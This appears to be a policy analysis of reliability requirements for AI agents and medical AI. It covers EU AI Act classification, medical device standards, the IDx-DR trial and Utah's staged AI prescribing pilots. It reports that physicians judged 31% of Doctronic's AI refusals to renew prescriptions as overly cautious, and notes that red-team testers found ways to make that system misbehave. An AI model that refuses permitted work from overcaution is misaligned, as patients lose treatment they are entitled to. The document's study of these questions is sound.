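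A company might use one general-purpose agent for all three in the same week. Suppose it handles 900 travel bookings and gets 99% of them right, then assesses 100 job applicants and gets 80% right. Its overall accuracy is 97.1%, but that figure isn't useful to the applicants, because the agent got 20% of their assessments wrong. A declared accuracy only makes sense for a particular use, so a provider that wants to cover hiring and credit needs separate tests and thresholds for each.

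An agent's use can also become high-risk partway through a task. An employee might ask the agent to plan a recruiting trip, and it books the flights, reserves a room and then goes through 200 CVs to decide whom to invite. Only the last step is a high-risk use. But the Act classifies whole systems, and its testing duties apply before a system goes into service, so the risk assessment can't wait until the agent reaches the CVs.

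AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes a slower version of the same problem: a team connects a document summariser to hiring records, then asks it to rank applicants. The guide recommends reviewing the agent's risk class whenever its purpose, tools, data access or affected users change. Blocking the agent's access to applicant records would be more dependable, because it does not rely on an employee noticing that a request puts the agent in a higher risk class.

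Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, linked systems whose outputs influence a decision count as one system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The declared accuracy should therefore be that of the combined system. If three agents work in sequence, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the combined system is right only about 86% of the time, assuming independent errors.

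Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class either. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission reasons that a reviewer does not alter the purpose or field of use. That makes sense for deciding whether the duties apply, since a company could otherwise escape them by having someone click "approve". But it also makes the class a poor guide to how reliable the agent has to be. In the first section's example, review raised the acceptable error rate about fourfold but would not have changed the class.

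### Who becomes the provider when a deployer repurposes an agent

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. It then takes over the provider's duties, including risk management, testing and declaring the system's accuracy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and so may take on the provider's obligations.

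The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the burden on the original provider. If a company presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them.

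When an employer uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, who counts as the provider of a high-risk system therefore depends heavily on how the supplier described the agent's uses. If the supplier advertised it for any office task and excluded nothing, the supplier is probably the provider. If the supplier's materials clearly and consistently ruled out hiring, the employer probably becomes the provider and may not realise it.

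That employer would find it hard to set an error limit. The original supplier must normally tell a new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, and under the Omnibus it can be fined for failing to do so. But this duty does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would have to test the agent without help from the company that knows most about how it fails.

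Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses and leave the risk with their customers. This is reasonable if the exclusion prevents those uses, because an agent that nobody tested for hiring should not be used for it. The exclusion is much less effective if the agent will rank applicants for anyone who asks. A supplier could make its exclusion credible by having the agent refuse such requests and measuring how often it does.

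The law is not settled, since the Commission's guidelines are a draft and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class through the purpose it states for the agent, or whether authorities may look at how people use it. The uncertainty is greater for agents than for most software because their uses are hard to determine in advance.

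### Whether the Act should contain numbers

The best argument for flexible wording is that no single error rate would suit every high-risk use. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant, overestimating a borrower's income and failing to stop a lift differ in how much harm they do and whether it can be undone. Even within hiring, the right limit depends on what the employer would do without the agent. An agent that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants could be much better than a tired manager reading 400 CVs, or much worse than a careful panel reading 12.

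A number in the law could also become outdated. The error rate on the Princeton airline tasks roughly halved in less than five months, while the Omnibus took about eight months to go from proposal to law. Because Recital 74 refers to the state of the art, the expected accuracy can rise as the technology improves, without a new vote.

But a state-of-the-art standard compares an agent with other AI systems, so providers could all meet it with agents that are too unreliable for the job. The requirement for acceptable residual risk ought to prevent this, but that depends on what "acceptable" means. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 requires a provider to compare its system with a human worker, or to weigh the harm from failures against the benefit of using the system.

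Setting a maximum rate for some harms is also politically difficult. Regulators can say how often a valve may stick, but a published limit for discriminatory rejections might look like permission to discriminate up to that level. Every screening agent still has some rate of discriminatory rejections, and under the Act its provider decides whether that rate is acceptable.

The main criticism of the Act is that its classes determine how much paperwork a provider must produce, not how reliable the system must be. For example, *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed robustness tests. A provider could answer yes to both with an error rate of 1% or 30%. Documentation still has some value, because a deployer or a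 court can use it later, and a company that has to write down a 30% error rate may decide not to sell the product.

The classes are also coarse. The AI Act has one high-risk class, with the same wording on accuracy for every system in it, whereas aviation's limits get stricter with each severity class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes this to an abstract assessment of risk, in which lawmakers judged types of use in advance and left part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers. The high-risk classification therefore means a company must set a limit, but gives it almost no help in choosing one.

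*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* defends proportional controls but argues that further guidance and legislation are needed to keep them effective. The Commission must publish guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which could include worked examples of acceptable residual risk for common uses.

There are fairly strong reasons not to set a universal limit, but they don't justify letting each provider choose its own metric. If every company that sells a screening agent had to measure and report the share of qualified applicants it rejects in the same way, employers could compare products and authorities could see which ones were unusually bad. Article 15 only asks the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until common ones exist, a provider that declares 95% accuracy and a competitor that declares 90% may be measuring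 different things, so the second product could be the safer one.

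## Medical device practice and where it conflicts with the AI Act

The AI Act leaves each provider to decide what residual risk is acceptable. Medical device makers have had to make that decision for decades and have an established method for it. Like the Act, the method sets no universal error rates, but it can produce one for a particular use. One company did this for a diabetic eye disease test that works without a doctor, setting its targets for missed cases and false alarms before the trial.

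### Judging each hazard under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The disease can cause blindness, but early treatment greatly reduces the danger.

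The company first writes a plan that states which risks it will accept. It then lists the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and works out how each could hurt someone. One hazard is a false all-clear. If 10% of patients have the disease and the software misses 13% of them, 1.3% of tests give a sick patient a false all-clear. If 1% of those patients lose some sight before their next yearly test, the probability of harm per test is 1.3% × 1%, or about 1.3 in 10,000.

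A companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, has an example scale that runs from "frequent" (at least one in 1,000) to "improbable" (less than one in a million). On that scale, the loss of sight is "probable" per test, the second-highest level. But the company chooses whether to measure the probability per test or over a longer period. Over 20 yearly tests, the same patient's probability of harm is about one in 385, which is "frequent".

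If a risk is above the company's limit, the standard ranks the ways to reduce it. A safer design comes first, such as software that refers more borderline cases to a specialist. Protective measures come next, such as refusing to grade a blurred photograph. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people following them. The company must also check whether a measure creates new risks. For example, referring more borderline cases sends more healthy people to a specialist.

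If the residual risk is still above the limit and the company cannot practicably reduce it further, the company may accept the risk only if the medical benefit outweighs it. The company then evaluates the residual risk of the whole device, and reopens the analysis if complaints or new data contradict its estimates.

ISO 14971 weighs benefit against harm, as the break-even formula in the first section does. The formula measures both in dollars, but ISO 14971 has no common unit, so two companies can set different limits for the same hazard. Their freedom is limited because they need clinical evidence of the benefit, and an outside body or regulator reviews all but the lowest-risk devices.

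### When nobody can estimate how often software fails

A separate standard, IEC 62304, covers the development of medical device software. It has three safety classes, based on the harm a software failure could cause after allowing for safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Possible harm | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk | Written requirements, system tests and a process for fixing problems |
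| B | Non-serious injury | Also a design of the software's structure, and tests of its parts separately and together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design of every unit |

To choose the class, the maker assumes the probability of software failure is 1. Engineers have no agreed way to estimate the true probability, for much the same reasons that led aviation authorities to use assurance levels. The maker may still consider how likely a failure is to hurt someone.

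If a drug pump's software could command ten times the right dose and nothing else would prevent the overdose, the software is in class C. If a separate mechanical limiter makes a harmful flow impossible, the software may drop to class A, even though it is no more reliable. The limiter works like the payment cap on the refund agent.

This assumption suits a bug that swaps two patients' results. It fits a missed case of retinopathy less well, because the software may have worked exactly as designed and a trial can measure how often it misses cases. Many of an AI agent's mistakes are hard to treat in either way, because they aren't bugs and no trial can cover everything people will ask of an agent that accepts open-ended requests. For those mistakes, aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is the better guide.

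### Device classes in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes by risk, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the resulting decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I, where makers generally assess their own products. From class IIa upwards, they need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

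Rule 11 focuses on how severe the harm could be and barely covers how likely it is. Missed retinopathy can lead to permanent blindness, which supports class III. A manufacturer could argue that a lower class is enough because the next yearly test would usually catch the disease in time.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class I devices need no review before sale. For class II, manufacturers usually show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new device type and sets conditions for it. Manufacturers of later products can then show equivalence to that first device.

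### The limits set for IDx-DR

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, as the first device to screen for a disease without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

The trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The operators had no experience photographing eyes and received about four hours of training. The maker of IDx-DR could not change the software during the trial. For comparison, professional photographers took more detailed images and scans of the same patients, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. The independent grading matters because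 Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

The company set targets in advance for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). "Healthy" here includes patients with only mild retinopathy.

| | Target | Result | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.4% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% | 556 of 621 |

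The trial recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease. After correcting for this, the paper gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Another 33 patients got no result because their photographs were not good enough.

The trial's 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so it did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The formal statistical tests only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did by a wide margin. At the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed about 730 diseased patients instead of 198 to put the whole interval above 85%, or about 3,000 participants at the same prevalence. A reliability requirement based on the 85% figure should therefore specify whether it applies to the sensitivity observed in testing or to the true sensitivity.

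### Why missed cases and false alarms had different limits

A missed case delays treatment for a disease that can blind, while a false alarm causes some worry and a visit to a specialist. The limits allow the software to miss 15% of diseased patients and to refer 17.5% of healthy ones. Although these percentages are similar, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, they allow 15 missed cases and about 158 false alarms. If a missed case does about ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the two limits allow roughly the same total harm.

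That calculation depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 73% of the patients whom the software referred had the disease. If only 10% of patients had it, that share would fall to 48%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The sensitivity limit also counts all missed cases equally, whether the patient needs treatment this month or has disease that would still be treatable in a year. A separate limit for sight-threatening disease would address this, but testing it would require enough patients with that disease.

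A test that misses 13% of cases can still find more disease than eye specialists do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which specialists who examined patients directly had a sensitivity of 33% to 73% against similar reference standards. Many patients also never see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during a clinic visit or a referral. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. If sick and healthy patients are equally likely to attend, a test that reaches everyone and misses 13% of cases would find 87% of the disease, while a perfect specialist who sees 22% of patients would find about 22%.

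### Updates, generative AI and agents at the FDA

The FDA put IDx-DR in class II and set conditions for similar devices, including clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, user training, and a protocol that identifies which technical changes could significantly affect safety. It later cleared competitors, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, based on comparisons with existing devices.

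A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

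For the retinal test, a plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from a new camera if sensitivity and specificity stay above their limits. With 200 diseased patients in the test set, the margin of error on sensitivity is about five percentage points either way, so a fall from 87% to 84% could easily go unnoticed. If the company tries many versions on the same images and releases the one that passes, the result will also overstate that version's performance.

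Generative AI fits this system less well. The FDA discussed it with its digital health advisers in November 2024, and again in November 2025 with a focus on mental health products. By the second meeting, the agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but no generative ones for mental health. At these meetings, it said that a generative product, like any other software, is a device if its intended use is medical. It also noted the problems of false outputs, the difficulty of testing open-ended outputs, and device makers' dependence on models that another company controls.

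US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation, provided they don't have to rely primarily on its recommendations and can review the basis for them. The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. An agent that treats patients on its own does not qualify, because no clinician reviews its recommendations before it acts on them. The January guidance has no separate category for agents.

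A change control plan would also be hard to write for such an agent, because the device maker can describe its own retraining in advance but not what a supplier will change in the next version of a general-purpose model. The maker would have to keep the old version running or repeat the tests whenever it switched to a new one.

### Hazards and classes under the two EU laws

In Europe, the AI Act adds a second set of duties for these products. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the Act fits with medical device law. The guidance covers risk, conformity assessment and planned changes to products (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*).

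OpenRegulatory's guidance explainer, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), describes most AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk under the Act, but the Act does not change their device class. Software that grades acne and software that looks for strokes can therefore both be high-risk under the Act despite having very different hazards. Article 9 limits this conflict because it applies to each hazard separately, as ISO 14971 does.

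The boundary between device classes I and IIa matters most, because moving a product down to class I generally removes both the need for a notified body and the Act's high-risk duties. TMF (2026), a German medical research network, wants Rule 11 to take more account of context and use. It also wants separate routes for rare diseases and children's medicine, where products may disappear if evidence and certification cost more than the market can support. The concern is reasonable, since a trial for a disease with 50 known patients could not enroll 198 cases, the number in the IDx-DR trial. But relaxing Rule 11 would also narrow the reach of the AI Act's high-risk duties without any amendment to the Act.

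### Harm to rights as well as health

Under ISO 14971, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act also covers fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination.

Suppose the retinal test detects 90% of cases in a group that makes up 80% of diseased patients, and 75% in the other 20%. Its overall sensitivity is 87%, so it meets the 85% minimum. A maker following ISO 14971 would count all the missed cases as harm to health. It might still accept the risk for both groups, because a test that finds 75% of cases is better than no test. Under the AI Act, the maker would also have to consider the unequal treatment itself.

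The medical device method doesn't adapt easily to discrimination, which has no obvious place on a severity scale that runs from discomfort to death. A manufacturer can weigh a patient's risk of harm against the benefit to that patient, but it is much harder to justify a disadvantage to one group by a benefit to another. Setting a minimum sensitivity for each group would be clearer than using one overall risk score, though testing would require more patients.

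### How far to reduce the residual risk

The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Article 9 of the AI Act requires risks to be reduced as far as technically feasible, with no explicit test of benefit.

The difference matters when a safer version of a product helps fewer people. The company could stop its retinal software from grading the most difficult 30% of photographs. The software would make fewer mistakes, but 300 of every 1,000 patients would leave without a result. If only 22% of them saw a specialist, as in the referral group of the young people's trial, 234 would go unexamined. Under device law, the company could reject the change because it does more harm than good. A strict reading of Article 9 would favour the change because it is technically feasible and reduces the risk of a wrong result.

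An assessor would probably not insist on that reading. The word "acceptable" in Article 9 leaves room to consider what happens to patients without the test, and the article lets makers combine its risk process with the one they already run under other EU laws. But makers have to rely on an interpretation of Article 9, whereas the MDR's text settles the question explicitly.

### Double assessment and later updates

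OpenRegulatory explains that a device maker can add the AI Act's controls to its existing quality system, technical documents and monitoring rather than build a separate system, as long as it fully covers both sets of requirements. The same notified body can check both together. Murovec, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke, still calls this a dual conformity assessment, and the assessor does have more to examine.

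Notified bodies were already short of capacity before the AI Act. According to the European Commission's proposal to revise the device rules, this shortage was one reason essential devices risked disappearing from the market. The EU therefore gave older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply with the MDR. Requiring notified bodies to have AI expertise as well could create another bottleneck.

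The two laws also treat updates differently. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider planned and documented those changes at the first assessment. The original MDR has no matching exemption, and a notified body may have to approve a change that affects a device's safety or performance. The company could therefore retrain its retinal software as planned and comply with the AI Act, but still need approval under device law. The FDA designed its change control plans to avoid this kind of delay, and TMF has asked the EU for clear rules on changes.

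### What became of the proposal to move medical devices

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 kept medical devices in the Act's main high-risk regime but postponed the duties. In December, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would instead move the two device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which covers aircraft and cars (quoted by the German Medical Association, Bundesärztekammer 2026). The Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply directly to devices.

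The European Parliament tried to make a similar change through the Omnibus, but the Council successfully opposed it. The deal of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices in the main regime, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), but exempted some industrial AI. The Parliament named machinery as the sector freed from overlapping rules. MedTech Europe also reports that the Omnibus introduced a possible way to limit some of the Act's requirements where a sector's own law offers equivalent protection.

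The December proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection bodies, responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B.

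### Arguments for and against the move

Industry's main argument is that the AI Act duplicates medical device rules. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The trade association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would add no meaningful safety check, because the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. It also expects the extra work to delay patients' access to new products.

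The example is convincing for the duties that both laws share. It doesn't cover what device law handles only partly or leaves out, such as discrimination that doesn't show up in the overall results, or the duties of a hospital that uses the software.

Patient and public health campaigners worry about those gaps. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed Parliament's earlier attempt because AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful high-risk obligations. The offer to copy the Act's requirements into device law did not satisfy the group. One reason for caution is that devices could leave the main regime before anyone has written the replacement rules.

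The testing bodies had already warned in September, in TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), against an exit from the AI Act "in the slipstream" of the device reform. Both sides have a financial interest, since testing bodies earn money from assessments and device makers save money by avoiding them. An independent check on whether the risk limits are too generous is still valuable here, because device makers choose those limits themselves.

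The Bundesärztekammer suggests either dropping the move or writing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties for deployers into the MDR. The second option would address most of the industry's complaint and keep the Act's content. It would work best if lawmakers also resolved the differences over benefit and updates instead of copying both versions into one law.

None of these proposals would set an error rate. A notified body would still have to judge whether a limit like IDx-DR's 85% is strict enough for the device it is assessing. Device makers also don't know which law to prepare for. The Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to them from 2 August 2028, but if the move to Section B takes effect before then, those duties will never apply to medical devices directly.

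## Utah's prescribing pilots, where supervision is reduced in stages

IDx-DR had to meet fixed targets in a trial before the FDA let clinics use it without a doctor. Utah is instead piloting two AI systems that prescribe drugs to real patients. Physicians check everything each system does at first, then check less as its record grows. Doctronic's AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. Nolla Health's AI has issued new acne prescriptions since 5 October 2026.

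### The waiver and who pays for harm

Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. The state's AI office can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time, in return for monthly reports and the right to end the arrangement at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Although it is titled a draft, all parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the licensing division will not act against the company for letting its AI renew prescriptions, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

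Injured patients can still sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bans such disclaimers from the start. Applicants must also give the state their insurance policy, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

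These terms affect how reliable the AI has to be for the company to make money. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the $4 were all profit and each failure cost the company $200, the break-even error rate from the first section would be about 2%. If each failure cost it $1 million, the rate would be one in 250,000, even though the harm to the patient could be the same.

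### What the two systems may prescribe

Doctronic's AI can renew 191 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed them. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the AI checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. A Utah physician takes over if the records show a different dose, the answers conflict or the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician.

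Nolla's AI treats adults with mild to moderate acne, using a questionnaire and photographs of the face. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that anything that isn't topical goes to a clinician.

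### How supervision falls

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |
| Conditions for reducing supervision | Benchmarks with no stated values | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

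Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reported the three stages for Nolla. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. It reports that physicians review a sample of 10% of each month's prescriptions in the final stage, whereas ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews. Physicians will also continue to review every escalation and side effect. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks in total, so sampling cannot start before 28 December 2026.

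Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ too. Dinsmore describes physician approval for the first 250 renewals of each drug class, not the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If 1,000 patients each had one renewal, the company would check about 100 cases.

### What each stage can show

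If neither AI made any errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound on Nolla's error rate of about 3% after its first 100 patients and about 0.6% after its first 500. For Doctronic, the bound would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

Neither pilot requires an error-free record. Nolla can move to the next stage with five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of meeting the 95% agreement target.

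Doctronic's 250 patients are also spread over 191 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so a mistake specific to one drug could easily go unnoticed. Dinsmore's version of the rule would be much stricter, since physicians would have to approve 250 renewals of anticoagulants alone.

The requirement of no serious adverse events is easy to meet by chance. European drug leaflets call a side effect rare if it affects between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 people. If Nolla's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 patients without a serious event. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use its system in the first year, but after seven months the pilot was still in its first stage.

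Even a large count of harmed patients would not isolate the AI's mistakes, because a correctly prescribed drug can still harm a patient. To measure the harm it adds, researchers would need to compare the AI's patients with similar patients whose prescriptions came from physicians.

### How quickly a sample reveals a rise in errors

Suppose Nolla's AI issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. A software update then raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. The physician would find about one error every five weeks before the update and about three every five weeks after it. A single error is therefore weak evidence about whether the rate has changed.

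One workable rule is to investigate when 13 weeks of reviews contain six or more errors. This would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time at the old error rate and detect the problem about 80% of the time at the new rate. Over those 13 weeks the AI would issue 2,600 prescriptions, of which about 78 would be wrong, compared with 26 at the old rate. If the physician recognised only half the errors, the same test would take 26 weeks.

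Rare faults are much harder to find. If the update caused a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 1,000, the weekly sample would have only a 2% chance of including one. It would take about 150 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one, but the pilot lasts only 52 weeks. If the update made 20% of prescriptions wrong, the physician would find about four errors in the first week and would probably notice the problem at once.

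The number of cases in a sample matters more than the percentage. If Doctronic processed 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 500. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would increase the expected errors in that sample from 5 to 15, which reviewers would probably notice within one month. A small service that checks 10% of its cases could take far longer to notice the same change, so a sampling rule should set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage.

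### Why the drug list matters more than the counts

Neither pilot's early stages can rule out rare, severe harm, so most of the protection has to come from limiting what the AI can prescribe. Nolla's AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, even if it misjudges a patient. But restricting its prescriptions does not limit the harm from a missed diagnosis, such as a skin cancer that the AI treats as acne.

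Doctronic's list is much broader. It includes vitamin D, but also apixaban, an anticoagulant that can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians working with the state removed several riskier drugs before the launch. In May, after members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed also removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill. If a patient answered yes to any of these questions, the AI would pass them to a physician. Patients would also start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90.

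Clinicians identified these risks from what they knew about the drugs, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. But the exclusions are less strict than they appear. The memorandum says the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant.

### Objections and the state's replies

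In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. The board argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewing a prescription without a physician's review at that point, since a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Another criticism, in Drug Topics (2026), is that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The physician who wrote the original prescription may not know about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

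The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did not answer the objection to the later stages. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and it involved board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

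The May memorandum makes a better case by comparing the AI with the ways people get refills now. Covering physicians often approve requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the AI helps some patients stay on treatment, a strict requirement could do more harm than good.

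This is close to the average-driver standard for self-driving cars, while the licensing board wants something more like the careful and competent driver standard. The state admits its comparison is imperfect. Pharmacists and emergency doctors can talk to or examine the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic handles. The state still recommended only that the company encourage patients to share their health records or have a free telehealth appointment.

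Deliberate misuse is a separate concern. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page notes that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to make the system misbehave. Excluding controlled substances removes the most obvious reason to trick it. A legal question also remains unresolved. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs FDA review. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, examine the FDA's role in Doctronic's case.

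### Whether agreement with a physician means the AI is right

Doctronic's results for the first five months, reported by Fierce Healthcare, come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and called the other 31% overly cautious. The state reports no serious incidents and has started an independent review.

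The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician could overturn an objection but not an approval. If second physicians had also read the approved cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

An AI can also agree with physicians in some cases without any skill. If the published shares cover all cases, physicians agreed on first review with about 85% of the AI's decisions to renew or decline. An AI that renewed everything would have reached about 74% agreement. Nolla's target has the same weakness. If physicians would accept one standard cream for 95% of patients, an AI that prescribed it to everyone would meet the target.

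The AI and the physician can also agree and both be wrong. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on apixaban about unusual bruising, both could approve a dangerous refill. Seeing the AI's recommendation first may also sway physicians, as it did the radiologists described in the first section.

Disagreement doesn't prove that the AI is wrong, either. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Where they differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's work 36.1% of the time. The agreement rate also depends heavily on which decision the reviewers compare. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, so at least 18% of patients got matching plans despite different diagnoses.

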